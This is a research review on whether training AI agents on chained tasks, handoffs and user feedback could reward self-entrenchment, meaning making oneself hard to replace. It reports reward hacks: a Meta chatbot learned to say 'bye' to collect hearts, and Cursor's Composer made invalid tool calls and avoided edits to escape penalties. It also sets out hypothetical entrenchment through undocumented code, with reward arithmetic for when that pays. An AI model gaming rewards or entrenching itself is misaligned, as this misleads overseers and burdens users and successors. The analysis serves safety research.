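With γ at 0.6, their model succeeded on 85.9% of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, 84.4% of shopping tasks and 54.6% of simulated science experiments, compared with 83.6%, 77.3% and 46.1% for the strongest baseline. Under this rule, the agent can't earn credit later for anything it does while solving a task, however much it would help.

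### Notes that a different model has to read

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, trained a model to keep a memory bank across the sessions of a long conversation. The model picks out facts and then adds, updates or deletes entries. A separate model uses the bank to answer questions about the conversation. The score for session t is

Rₜ = F1(M, Qₜ) − λ × excess(M)

M is the memory bank and Qₜ is the set of questions whose evidence appeared in session t. F1 measures the word overlap between the answers and the correct ones. The last term penalizes a bank that grows beyond a set share of the conversation so far.

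Memory makes credit assignment harder. The usual method runs the same conversation several times in parallel and rewards the runs that score above average. But after a few sessions each run has a different memory bank, and a good score for session 10 may be due to an entry from session 3. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners had a similar problem when they credited their current action with the reward for an earlier one. Yan and colleagues combine two comparisons to make credit assignment with memory more accurate. They score each session's questions on the final memory bank, so a useful entry raises the score only if it survives later edits. They also rerun some sessions several times from one saved copy of the bank and compare those reruns only with each other.

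They lengthened the training chains in stages, from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the method reached an F1 of 50.60, compared with 43.14 for Memory-R1, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. When the answering model was held fixed, leaving out the stages cut F1 from 49.67 to 24.12, as early mistakes in the memory spread to later sessions.

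Throughout this training, GPT-OSS-120B answered the questions with its weights fixed, so notes in a private shorthand would have scored badly unless it could read them too. The notes also raised the F1 of an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which had not been their reader in training, from 26.4 to 45.2. *CODESKILL* (2026) applies the same idea to programming by training one model to write reusable instructions meant to improve the performance of a separate, frozen coding agent. When notes have to work for another model, training directly rewards keeping them readable. But answering questions from someone's notes requires much less than taking over their job, and neither method rewards the writer for keeping a job.

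### Chains in which the work itself persists

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, give the agent a workspace that lasts for a whole episode. When the agent's context fills up, the system replaces it, but the files and any code changes remain. The agent's return is the discounted sum of the task rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training maximizes this return on average across four environments: shopping, software repair, research with a search tool, and machine-learning experiments. A shopping episode links six sessions, with the transcript cleared between them, so a later purchase depends on what the agent wrote down about earlier ones. Later rewards reinforce everything the agent generates, including its notes. The trained 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 54.4% of tasks on average, against 48.0% for the best alternative. The share of episodes in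 which it saved something the system didn't require, then retrieved and used it, rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last.

An agent could make itself hard to replace in such a workspace, for example by writing code that only it can follow. But the workspace lasts no longer than the episode, and the same agent does all the work in it.

Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, come closer to ordinary software maintenance. Each task in their chains starts from the repository as the previous task left it, so a mess stays in place. Yet the score for a session depends only on its own task:

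R = W − n if the agent solves the task, and αf otherwise

Here n is the number of steps taken, f is the share of the relevant tests that pass, and α is a fixed weight. W is large enough that solving the task slowly always earns more reward than not solving it. A frozen copy of the original model writes the notes for the next task, so the agent gets no reward for writing good notes or leaving the repository tidy. The method raised a 27-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 21.0% to 25.7%, with 17% fewer steps.

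### Convenience for oneself and obstruction of others

Training a model on chains of its own work rewards it for leaving that work in a state it can easily continue. Clear notes may help it do this, but so may a shorthand that only this model reads well. The shorthand could score slightly higher if it is quicker to write, or if the designers penalize length, as Chen and colleagues do for hints.

An agent can earn reward by making work harder for a successor only if a successor might take over within the scored span. But work can become hard to take over without obstruction, because what helps the same model may not be what a newcomer needs. Li and colleagues measured which parts of a session's record saved effort on the next task. Removing either the commands or the repository contents that the agent had read added steps, but removing the agent's written reasoning did not. They therefore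 designed notes that keep file locations and test commands and leave out the reasoning. These notes preserved the whole typical saving in steps with 6% of the text. For an agent that processes invoices, though, the reasoning might be the only record of why one supplier has to wait until the third of the month.

A small example shows how opacity can arise with no reward for being kept. Suppose the invoice agent does three tasks in a row and can document its scripts during task 1. This costs 0.05 of reward in task 1, because it uses up steps, and gives the same agent an extra 0.03 in each of tasks 2 and 3. With a discount of 0.9, the later gain is worth

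0.9 × 0.03 + 0.81 × 0.03 = 0.051

which is just more than the cost, so documenting barely pays. With LaMer's default discount of 0.6 the gain is worth only 0.029, and documenting doesn't pay. The break-even discount is about 0.88. Other ways of counting the later tasks give different answers:

| How training scores the actions in task 1 | Change in score from documenting |
|---|---|
| Sum over all three tasks | +0.010 |
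| Average over all three tasks | +0.003 |
| Discount of 0.9 | +0.001 |
| Discount of 0.6 | −0.021 |
| Task 1 alone | −0.050 |

At a discount of 0.6, a longer chain wouldn't help, because the weights 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on never add up to more than 1.5. A gain of 0.03 per task is therefore never worth more than 0.045. Designers usually choose the discount that gives the best results. In LaMer's tests, that was 0.6 on Sokoban and the web shop, and 0.9 on MineSweeper.

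The last row of the table applies to SkillRise if the agent writes its explanation while solving the task. If it writes the same explanation in the skill document afterward, the writing takes nothing away from task 1 and earns 0.029, so training favors it. A separate step for notes can therefore matter more than the discount.

Now suppose that a successor would gain 0.3 per task from the documentation, ten times as much as the agent that wrote the scripts. The 0.3 is invented, though researchers have measured the losses from such takeovers. Training never counts the successor's gain, because the same agent does all three tasks. With a discount of 0.6, the agent learns to skip the documentation. The customer then gets 0.05 more in task 1 and 0.06 less over tasks 2 and 3 combined, where a successor would lose 0.6. Skipping the documentation fits the definition of self-entrenchment, although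 the agent learned to do it only because it saved effort.

### What chained training satisfies, and what it lacks

By the rough formula, training favors an entrenching act when c × d × L > k. Chaining tasks mainly raises c, the share of a later score that training credits to the policy that acted. LaMer and Luo et al. both found that training on later success changed what agents did earlier, which suggests that this works in language models, at least in small ones and over short chains.

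Agents in these setups have less opportunity to make themselves hard to replace. In LaMer, ORBIT, Connect the Dots and SkillRise, only text carries over, so an agent could leave obscure notes but not scripts that nobody else can maintain. Luo and colleagues' workspace allows both, but only until the episode ends. Li and colleagues' repositories outlast the task, but the scoring doesn't credit an agent for the state it leaves them in.

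None of these methods ever hands the work to another agent, so replacement can't lower the score and d is zero. Chained training as it stands therefore doesn't reward an agent for being kept, and there is no gain to compare with that from easier ways to score.

That would change if the chain included a simulated client who could dismiss the agent. Several parts of such a setup already exist. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys training in which language models play the users and rewards range from task success to handling emotions well. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales agents on simulated customers, some of them skeptical or price-sensitive. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants that learned from a simulated user's satisfaction did better than those that learned from an outside judge. *Evaluating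 Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tests agents on simulated shoppers who rate their frustration at each turn and may give up, and it records abandonment as one of six ways a trial can end.

Suppose a developer combined a client like this with a lasting repository and a series of tasks, and the agent earned nothing after a dismissal. In the example with a discount of 0.9, documenting brings a net gain of only 0.0013. Let each later task be worth about 1 to the agent. If clear documentation made a rival easier to bring in, and so raised the chance of dismissal after task 1 by one percentage point, it would cost the agent

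0.01 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.017

Training would then discourage documentation it had just favored. It could also reward an act that only confused a successor, as long as the act lost the agent less than the 0.017 it protected.

The result depends on why the client leaves. A client who inspected the files and dismissed agents for leaving a mess would reward good documentation. An agent can lock in a simulated client only if leaving has a downside for the client. A shopper who walks away from a frustrating conversation has no scripts to hand over and no replacement to train, so an agent could not keep that shopper by leaving its work hard to read.

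## What is lost when another agent takes over

Training on chains of tasks involves only one agent, so it can't show how much a newcomer would lose. Other researchers have had a new agent take over existing work, or compared how well agents handle code from different authors. Most were studying how well agents maintain software or what is lost by switching models, and none set out to study entrenchment. Their results are still relevant if we distinguish work that is hard for any agent to continue from work that is harder for a newcomer than for the agent that produced it.

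### Measuring the incumbent's advantage

An incumbent may beat a successor on its own work simply because it is the better agent. To remove that effect, a researcher can compare the same two agents on neutral work, which neither of them produced:

incumbent advantage = (incumbent's score − successor's score on the incumbent's work) − (incumbent's score − successor's score on neutral work)

Neutral work could be human-written code that passes the same tests. Suppose two agents maintain invoice scripts, and the score is the share of follow-on tasks they solve:

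| Scripts the agents start from | Incumbent | Successor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Incumbent's, sloppy | 65% | 63% | 2 |
| Incumbent's, entrenching | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The sloppy scripts lower both agents' scores by 15 points, so the gap between them stays at 2 points and the incumbent advantage is zero. The entrenching scripts harm the incumbent's own results less, but they widen the gap by 20 points.

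Subtracting the incumbent's loss on its own scripts from the successor's loss on them gives the same number, here 24 − 4 = 20. This version is useful because many studies test a single agent on two kinds of code, which gives only one of the two losses.

An incumbent agent could outperform its replacement because it remembers the job, or because its model is good at reading work written in its own style. A fresh copy of the same model shares the style but lacks the memory. Comparing the incumbent with a fresh copy therefore isolates the effect of memory, and comparing the fresh copy with a different model isolates the effect of style.

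### Picking up an interrupted job

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what a successor loses when it inherits files without the history behind them. They interrupted an agent partway through each of 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with hidden tests. The interruptions came after the agent's first edit to the source code, its first test result, and its first edit following a failed test. A successor then continued from the frozen files. It received the files alone, with the full log of the first agent's actions, or with notes in the form of either a free-form summary or a form with fixed fields.

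In the main study, Qwen3.6-27B always started the work, and three open models of similar size took over at 181 points. In a wider check, each of the three models started some of the work, and all three took over at each of 510 handoff points. With four versions of the handover, that gave 6,120 takeovers.

The researchers counted events, meaning the successor's actions and the tool outputs that came back. These are the medians from the main study:

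| Successor to Qwen | Files only | Full log | Summary | Fixed-field notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

A successor with only the files could see a changed line but not why the first agent had changed it, which tests it had run or what had failed. It had to reread files, rerun tests and work out the intent again. This took the most events when the first agent had already reacted to a failed test, with medians of 122 for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. Giving the successor the full log cut events by 57–59%, and giving it notes cut them by 20–46%. All handovers with history also used 42–63% fewer prompt tokens, the units of text that the model reads.

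Losing the history mostly made the work slower and had a smaller effect on success. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Notes brought a statistically significant gain only for Devstral.

Qwen itself needed 99 events without the log and 41 with it. The 41 events are a reasonable estimate of what an incumbent that never left would need, so more than half of the 99 events came from losing the record, even though the model stayed the same. Every newcomer faces this extra work, including a fresh copy of the incumbent, but a customer can largely avoid it by keeping the log or asking for notes.

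Notes are an imperfect substitute for the full log. On one bug from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with the full log succeeded. On another, only the one with fixed-field notes did, because the notes recorded which test mattered and what the first agent was unsure of. A full log is also much longer. The successor's first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the log and about 10,000 with notes. After a year of invoice processing, nobody could hand over everything, and whoever wrote the notes would decide whether to mention the supplier who must wait until the third of the month. The models in this experiment wrote notes on request and had no stake in what happened next.

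### Switching models in the middle of a task

In *Handoff Debt*, the models that took over were of roughly the same class as the one they replaced. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper and a more expensive model from the same company, either Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with seven switching points in each direction, for 58,000 runs in total. The edited files always stayed in place. Depending on the run, the successor also received the full record of the earlier work, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself from the record, or nothing else.

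The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. Each column covers only tasks that the first model had not finished before the switch, so the figures for a single model differ between columns.

| | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Expensive model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
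| Switch with full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Switch with outgoing model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Switch with files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

A complete record can help or hurt, depending on which model wrote it and which one takes over. The stronger models did better without their predecessor's record. Sol solved 79.7% of the tasks when it inherited only Luna's files, but 67.5% when it also had to continue from Luna's reasoning. The weaker models did worse without the record. Luna's score fell 5.6 points when it didn't get Sol's, and the weaker models took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the switch with no record as they did with a summary.

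When Opus replaced Haiku, and when Haiku replaced Opus, the successor's score moved toward that of the model it replaced. Starting from nothing, Opus beat Haiku by 18.5 points, but when it took over Haiku's half-finished work with the full record, it beat Haiku's uninterrupted runs by only 8.5. If a blank start counts as neutral work, the difference is an apparent incumbent advantage of 10 points. The same calculation for the switch from Opus to Haiku gives −11 points, because Opus's work raised Haiku's score from 54.6% to 65.6%. The quality of the inherited work is enough to explain both results, without any special fit between a model and its own files.

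Comparing with a blank start also can't show whether another model's work in particular held Opus back, since any failed attempt, including its own, might have done so. The researchers would have needed to let a model take over from itself or from a different model of equal strength, and they did neither. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

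Their most useful result for replacement cost is that starting over was cheaper than continuing and solved more tasks. When Opus discarded Haiku's partial attempt and began again, the total was $0.90 per task, including Haiku's attempt, and Opus solved 79.2%. Continuing from Haiku's full record cost $1.61, and Opus solved 69.2%. The option to start over limits replacement cost, because a successor never has to spend more on understanding old work than it would spend on redoing it. For a bug fix, that limit is under a dollar. For the invoice scripts it could be very high, since some of what the incumbent learned came from suppliers' emails and past mistakes, and rewriting the code wouldn't recover that knowledge.

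The losses also depend on the kind of task. In Ganz and colleagues' web research tests with the GPT models, switching to the stronger model partway through recovered 95.8% of its quality advantage, compared with 36% in coding with the full record. Switching during web research still cost more than starting again.

### Whether models do best on their own work

A model might still find its own work easier to continue than another model's. The wider check in *Handoff Debt* allows a partial test. With only the files, Devstral needed a median of 173 events to continue its own work, 175 for Qwen's and 179 for Gemma's. With full logs, it needed 95 for its own work, 97 for Gemma's and only 73 for Qwen's. The models left off at different points, so small differences mean little, but these figures give no sign that Devstral found its own work easier to continue. KC and Budathoki ran all nine pairings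 but report effort by predecessor only for Devstral as the successor. Calculating the incumbent advantage would also require figures for the other models continuing Devstral's work.

The full calculation is possible for conversations. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write the early turns of dialogues, then had every model write the last turn of both its own dialogues and those begun by the other eight. They used two benchmarks with 200 dialogues each. One asked a series of questions about a passage, and the other added new formatting or wording requirements at each turn.

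A third model's dialogues can serve as the neutral work for any incumbent and successor. Averaged over every combination of three models, the incumbent advantage in these results is −0.4 points on the questions and −2.0 points on the requirements, meaning that models did slightly better on average when another model had started the conversation. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, gained the most. It satisfied all the requirements in 33.3% of its own dialogues and in 46.5% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun.

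Some models were exceptions to this average. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the largest advantage of the nine on the questions, about 1.8 points. It did worse on every other model's dialogues than on its own, while the other models lost nothing on average by taking over from DeepSeek. An incumbent can therefore have a positive advantage because it handles other agents' work badly, even if its own work isn't hard for others to take over. Finishing the last turn of a short conversation is far easier than taking over a repository, so these results are weak evidence about long jobs.

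Studies of agents' notes likewise find that most of their value carries over to other models. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a package of lessons built up by a mid-sized model raised its own score by 23.3 points and helped every other model that received it. Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points from such a package on a test of retail customer service, but only one point on an airline version, where it already scored near 90% without the package. A model's room for improvement mattered more than whether it had written the notes. According to *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), instructions based on several models' experience led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0–59.4% for instructions based on one model's.

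Handover notes can still be incomplete. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested notes by GPT-6-Astra on controlling a robot. The notes more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they never mentioned closing the gripper fully on a lifted object, because GPT-6-Astra always does that. Models without the habit didn't pick it up. An incumbent could gain an advantage this way without being rewarded for hiding anything, because agents tend not to write down what they do habitually. If the invoice agent always checks for duplicate payments before a transfer, it may leave that check out of its handover notes.

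### Agents that inherit their own code

Software maintenance studies follow agents over longer sequences of work but usually keep the same agent throughout. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, the source of the earlier scheduling library example, introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

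The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than from the developers' code. When they also had to keep all the earlier tasks' tests passing, the difference was 14.0 points. Most of the difference came from defects the agents had already introduced. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code failed some earlier tests before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with everything passing, compared with 23.7% from the developers' code. When the inherited code passed all its tests and didn't already solve the next task, there was no measurable difference. The agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

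The later agent was always the same system as the earlier one, in a fresh session with no memory of the earlier tasks, so the 5.6 points measure only the incumbent's own loss. If a different agent also lost 5.6 points on that code, the incumbent advantage would be zero, and if it lost 15, the advantage would be 9.4. The result for code that passes its tests has the same limit. An agent might find its own working code easy to extend while other agents struggled with it, and SWE-Maintain would not detect the difference.

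Still, the defects it found look more like sloppiness than entrenchment, since a function that returns the wrong answer does so for every agent that calls it, including its author. The original author may even be the worst choice to repair it. In one sequence, an agent wrote code that split text into lines incorrectly. When it was later asked to add a related feature, it read its own faulty logic and copied it into the new function. The agent had solved the same task when it started from the developer's version of the code.

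The finding about working code partly conflicts with that of Patel and colleagues, whose agents mostly did worse on agent-written code that had passed its tests. The kinds of task may explain some of the difference. SWE-Maintain leaves out pure refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Patel and colleagues found their largest average drop in refactoring, 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes. They also found that common measures of complexity did not predict which tasks would fail only on agent-written code. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors.

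That weakens the case for judging how hard an agent is to replace by how its code looks, and some of the evidence covers only how the code looks. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs from scratch and extend them as the requirements grew, over 196 stages in total. They measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the sequences and erosion in 77%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent added near-identical branches for each new option.

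The researchers compared these programs with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. At each stage, its verbosity grew 6.6 times as much, and its erosion 5.0 times as much, as the human projects' did between sampled versions. The people and agents were building different things, so this comparison is less controlled than the paired tests in SWE-Maintain. Instructing the agents to avoid bad habits helped at the start. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved completely also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases, the code still deteriorated as the agents extended it.

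Every agent in this experiment worked only on its own program, so there was no successor whose losses Orlanski and colleagues could measure.

### People as successors

The successor to a coding agent is often a person. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made almost nine in ten later changes to agents' code. The first paper also found that AI-generated files changed less often than human-written ones. The code may be stable, but the paper can't rule out that people rarely use it or find it hard to understand. Files would also change less often if a customer left undocumented scripts alone because nobody dared to touch them.

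An experiment can separate these explanations. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others without one. In the second, new participants received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality, with no significant difference on either measure.

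This is one of the few experiments to test what a successor loses, and it found no loss. But the participants in the first phase were people working with an assistant, and they presumably understood most of what they accepted. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. An agent that works alone for a day may leave much more for a newcomer to figure out. Patel and colleagues considered testing people on agent-written code but decided against it because it would have required recruiting many developers.

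### Which results bear on replacement

The studies differ in who took over and in what they compared:

| Study | Who continued the work | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| KC and Budathoki | The same model or another of similar size | Replacement cost from losing the record |
| Ganz and colleagues | A stronger or weaker model | Replacement cost, mixed with the quality of the earlier work |
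| Khraishi and colleagues | Each of nine models | Incumbent advantage, in short dialogues |
| Borg and colleagues | New people | Successor's loss on AI-assisted code |
| SWE-Maintain | The same system without its memory | Quality, as the incumbent's own loss |
| Patel and colleagues | The same model | Quality, as the incumbent's own loss |
| Orlanski and colleagues | The same agent without its memory | Quality of the code alone |

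Something is clearly lost when an agent is replaced, and the best-supported cause is missing history. None of the coding studies shows that a model's files are harder for other models to work with than for a fresh copy of the same model. The dialogue experiment, the only one with all the necessary comparisons, found no average advantage for a fresh copy over other models. An incumbent that keeps its memory does have an advantage over a successor that gets only the files, and that advantage lasts as long as the customer has no copy of what the incumbent knows.

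A direct test would have two agents of similar strength each maintain a project for several weeks, then swap some of the projects and give both agents a third, human-written one. It would also have to include agents that stood to gain from staying. No experiment here scored an agent on whether it kept the job, so the lack of an advantage for the original agent applies to models as developers train them now. Agents might still learn to create an advantage if their reward depended on keeping the job.

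## User feedback and return visits as reward

Companies that run AI products record how people respond to them, such as who liked a reply, who undid the agent's edits, and who came back the next week. Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have both described using such records to improve their models. Like a renewed contract, these records don't show whether people stay because the agent works well or because leaving would be a nuisance. Such feedback could therefore reward self-entrenchment in a way that chains of simulated tasks don't. The effect depends largely on how soon the feedback arrives, because an undocumented script may cause no trouble until someone else has to work on it.

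### Hearts as a stand-in for coming back

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can react to a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a training signal. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, plainly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they measured whether new users were still active between days 8 and 14 after first using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active, after controlling for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent. Thumbs-up reactions were associated with 5% higher odds, and thumbs-down reactions with 7% lower odds.

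Hearts may not cause anyone to return, since people who already like the chatbot probably send more hearts and also come back more. Even if the link were causal, the effect would be small, because users put hearts on only about 0.1% of replies. The largest increase that the training achieved, 28%, adds only 0.028 percentage points. By the same estimate, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

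The researchers trained a reward model, a network that scores replies, to predict from up to ten turns of conversation whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained a version of Llama 3 on this score together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tried three weights for hearts and tested the results on live users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
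|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column reflects a reward hack. Meta had picked hearts partly because they were linked to retention, but training on them taught the model to end conversations. People often send a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts began to add phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye in several turns in a row while the user was still talking to it. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

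The reward did not include retention. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's predictions and live heart rates across ten versions of the chatbot, but they warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model. A reward model has to score one reply at a time, and a single reply is usually weak evidence of whether someone will still be using the product two weeks later. They list retention and trust among the signals to explore in future work.

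### Engagement over a week

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Meta deployed eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was engagement, which meant getting people to chat more.

The researchers trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, or write feedback. They decided against using any of these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The main reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers used the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up only to help pick which sampled replies became training examples.

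Their reasons show how hard it is to credit the right reply. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and then a thumbs up to the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. Thumbs up also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this problem to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. A reply could therefore score well because earlier replies had pleased the user, much as a single-step ranking in Krueger and colleagues' dilemma reflected a learner's earlier actions.

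Reinforcement learning covered an even shorter span. It scored only the next reply to a fixed, partial conversation, so its reward did not depend on what the user did five turns later or the following week.

Meta considered longer-term behavior in its live tests. It typically gave each candidate model to 10% of traffic and the current model to another 10%, and compared them for seven days. Breadth was the average share of periods in that week in which a user engaged at all, so it measured return visits. Depth was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2% over the model it was tested against, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%.

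Version 12 failed. Breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet the reward model for user traffic had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful version. The figure for internal conversations was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard on an imperfect reward, and they have since tried to keep such win rates below 65%. The weekly test worked as a check on training here because it showed that replies that scored better individually didn't make people chat more over the week.

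The weekly tests also influenced which training methods and data Meta used for later versions. In one test, a model trained with a different reinforcement learning method had 1.52% higher breadth, and Meta switched to that method. In another, training on conversations with the latest model rather than older ones raised depth by 10.6%. Return visits therefore affected these choices, although no individual reply was rewarded for bringing someone back.

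This outer loop is much coarser than the population-based training that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to cooperate. Meta deployed eight versions in about nine months, whereas the toy experiments ranked whole populations every few steps. Training also began from Llama 3.1 rather than from a copy of the last winner, so habits could pass from one version to the next mainly through data. If a model happened to draw people back in a way that didn't make any single reply more appealing, the loop could keep that habit but would do little to refine it.

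### A coding agent updated every five hours

Coding agents leave behind a great deal that a successor would have to maintain, while chat characters leave little, so Cursor's training is more relevant to self-entrenchment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions.

A cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The attraction of this method is that a simulated environment can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. In live tests, Cursor reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

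| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent edit persists in codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Composer also found ways to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then went unpenalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

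In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictor had the opposite bias, scoring long answers above clarifying questions. Whether user feedback makes an agent ask too many questions or too few evidently depends on small details of how a company turns that feedback into a score.

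Jackson and colleagues also give the example of a model splitting code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity measure. Developers usually use such measures to keep code easy to maintain. But penalizing complicated code can produce code that looks simpler and is no easier for a successor to follow.

Cursor argues that reward hacks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is persuasive for hacks that cause visible trouble, such as Composer making fewer edits, which Cursor noticed on a chart. It is less reassuring about self-entrenchment, which could look like user loyalty and long-lasting code on the same charts.

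### Code that stays in place

An edit that persists in a codebase may have persisted because it was right. It may also have persisted because it was hard to remove, or because nobody looked at it again. Suppose users want to get rid of 20 out of every 100 edits and actually remove 18, so that 82 remain. The number remaining could rise to 84 in two ways:

| | Edits users want gone | Edits they remove | Edits that persist |
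|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 18 | 82 |
| Better edits | 18 | 16 | 84 |
| Edits that are harder to remove | 20 | 16 | 84 |

Both changes are a relative rise of 2.4%, close to what Cursor measured. Some of Cursor's gain may have come from code that was harder to remove, but this is an inference from how the measure works, and Jackson and colleagues report no such finding. They also don't say how long an edit has to last to count, or whether persistence is part of the reward or just a result they track.

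The other evidence favors the simpler explanation, that the edits improved. Messages from dissatisfied users fell at the same time. Programmers can also usually undo a recent edit with a click or restore an earlier version of the file. Edits become hard to remove once other code relies on them, but that normally takes more than an hour, and Composer currently gets feedback within an hour. Cursor could test the question directly by looking only at edits that users tried to undo and measuring how long it took and how often they gave up.

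Code that is hard to remove also doesn't necessarily make an agent hard to replace, since Composer may have as much trouble with it as a rival would. A record of which edits persisted can't show the difference. For the invoice agent, a measure of persistence would score a clear matching rule the same as an obscure one that the finance team was afraid to touch.

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect agents to work increasingly in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then come later and less often, but it should be a clearer signal of quality because users could test a finished piece of work instead of judging one edit. But the longer delay would also give hard-to-remove code more time to become an advantage for the agent, because more later work may depend on an early choice by the time anyone reviews it.

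### Whether people reward reliance

An agent can also become hard to replace because its users come to depend on it. Training on user feedback would encourage this if users gave higher ratings to conversations in which they deferred more to the agent's judgment.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They studied "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In one common pattern, users asked the model to write messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them word for word. Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

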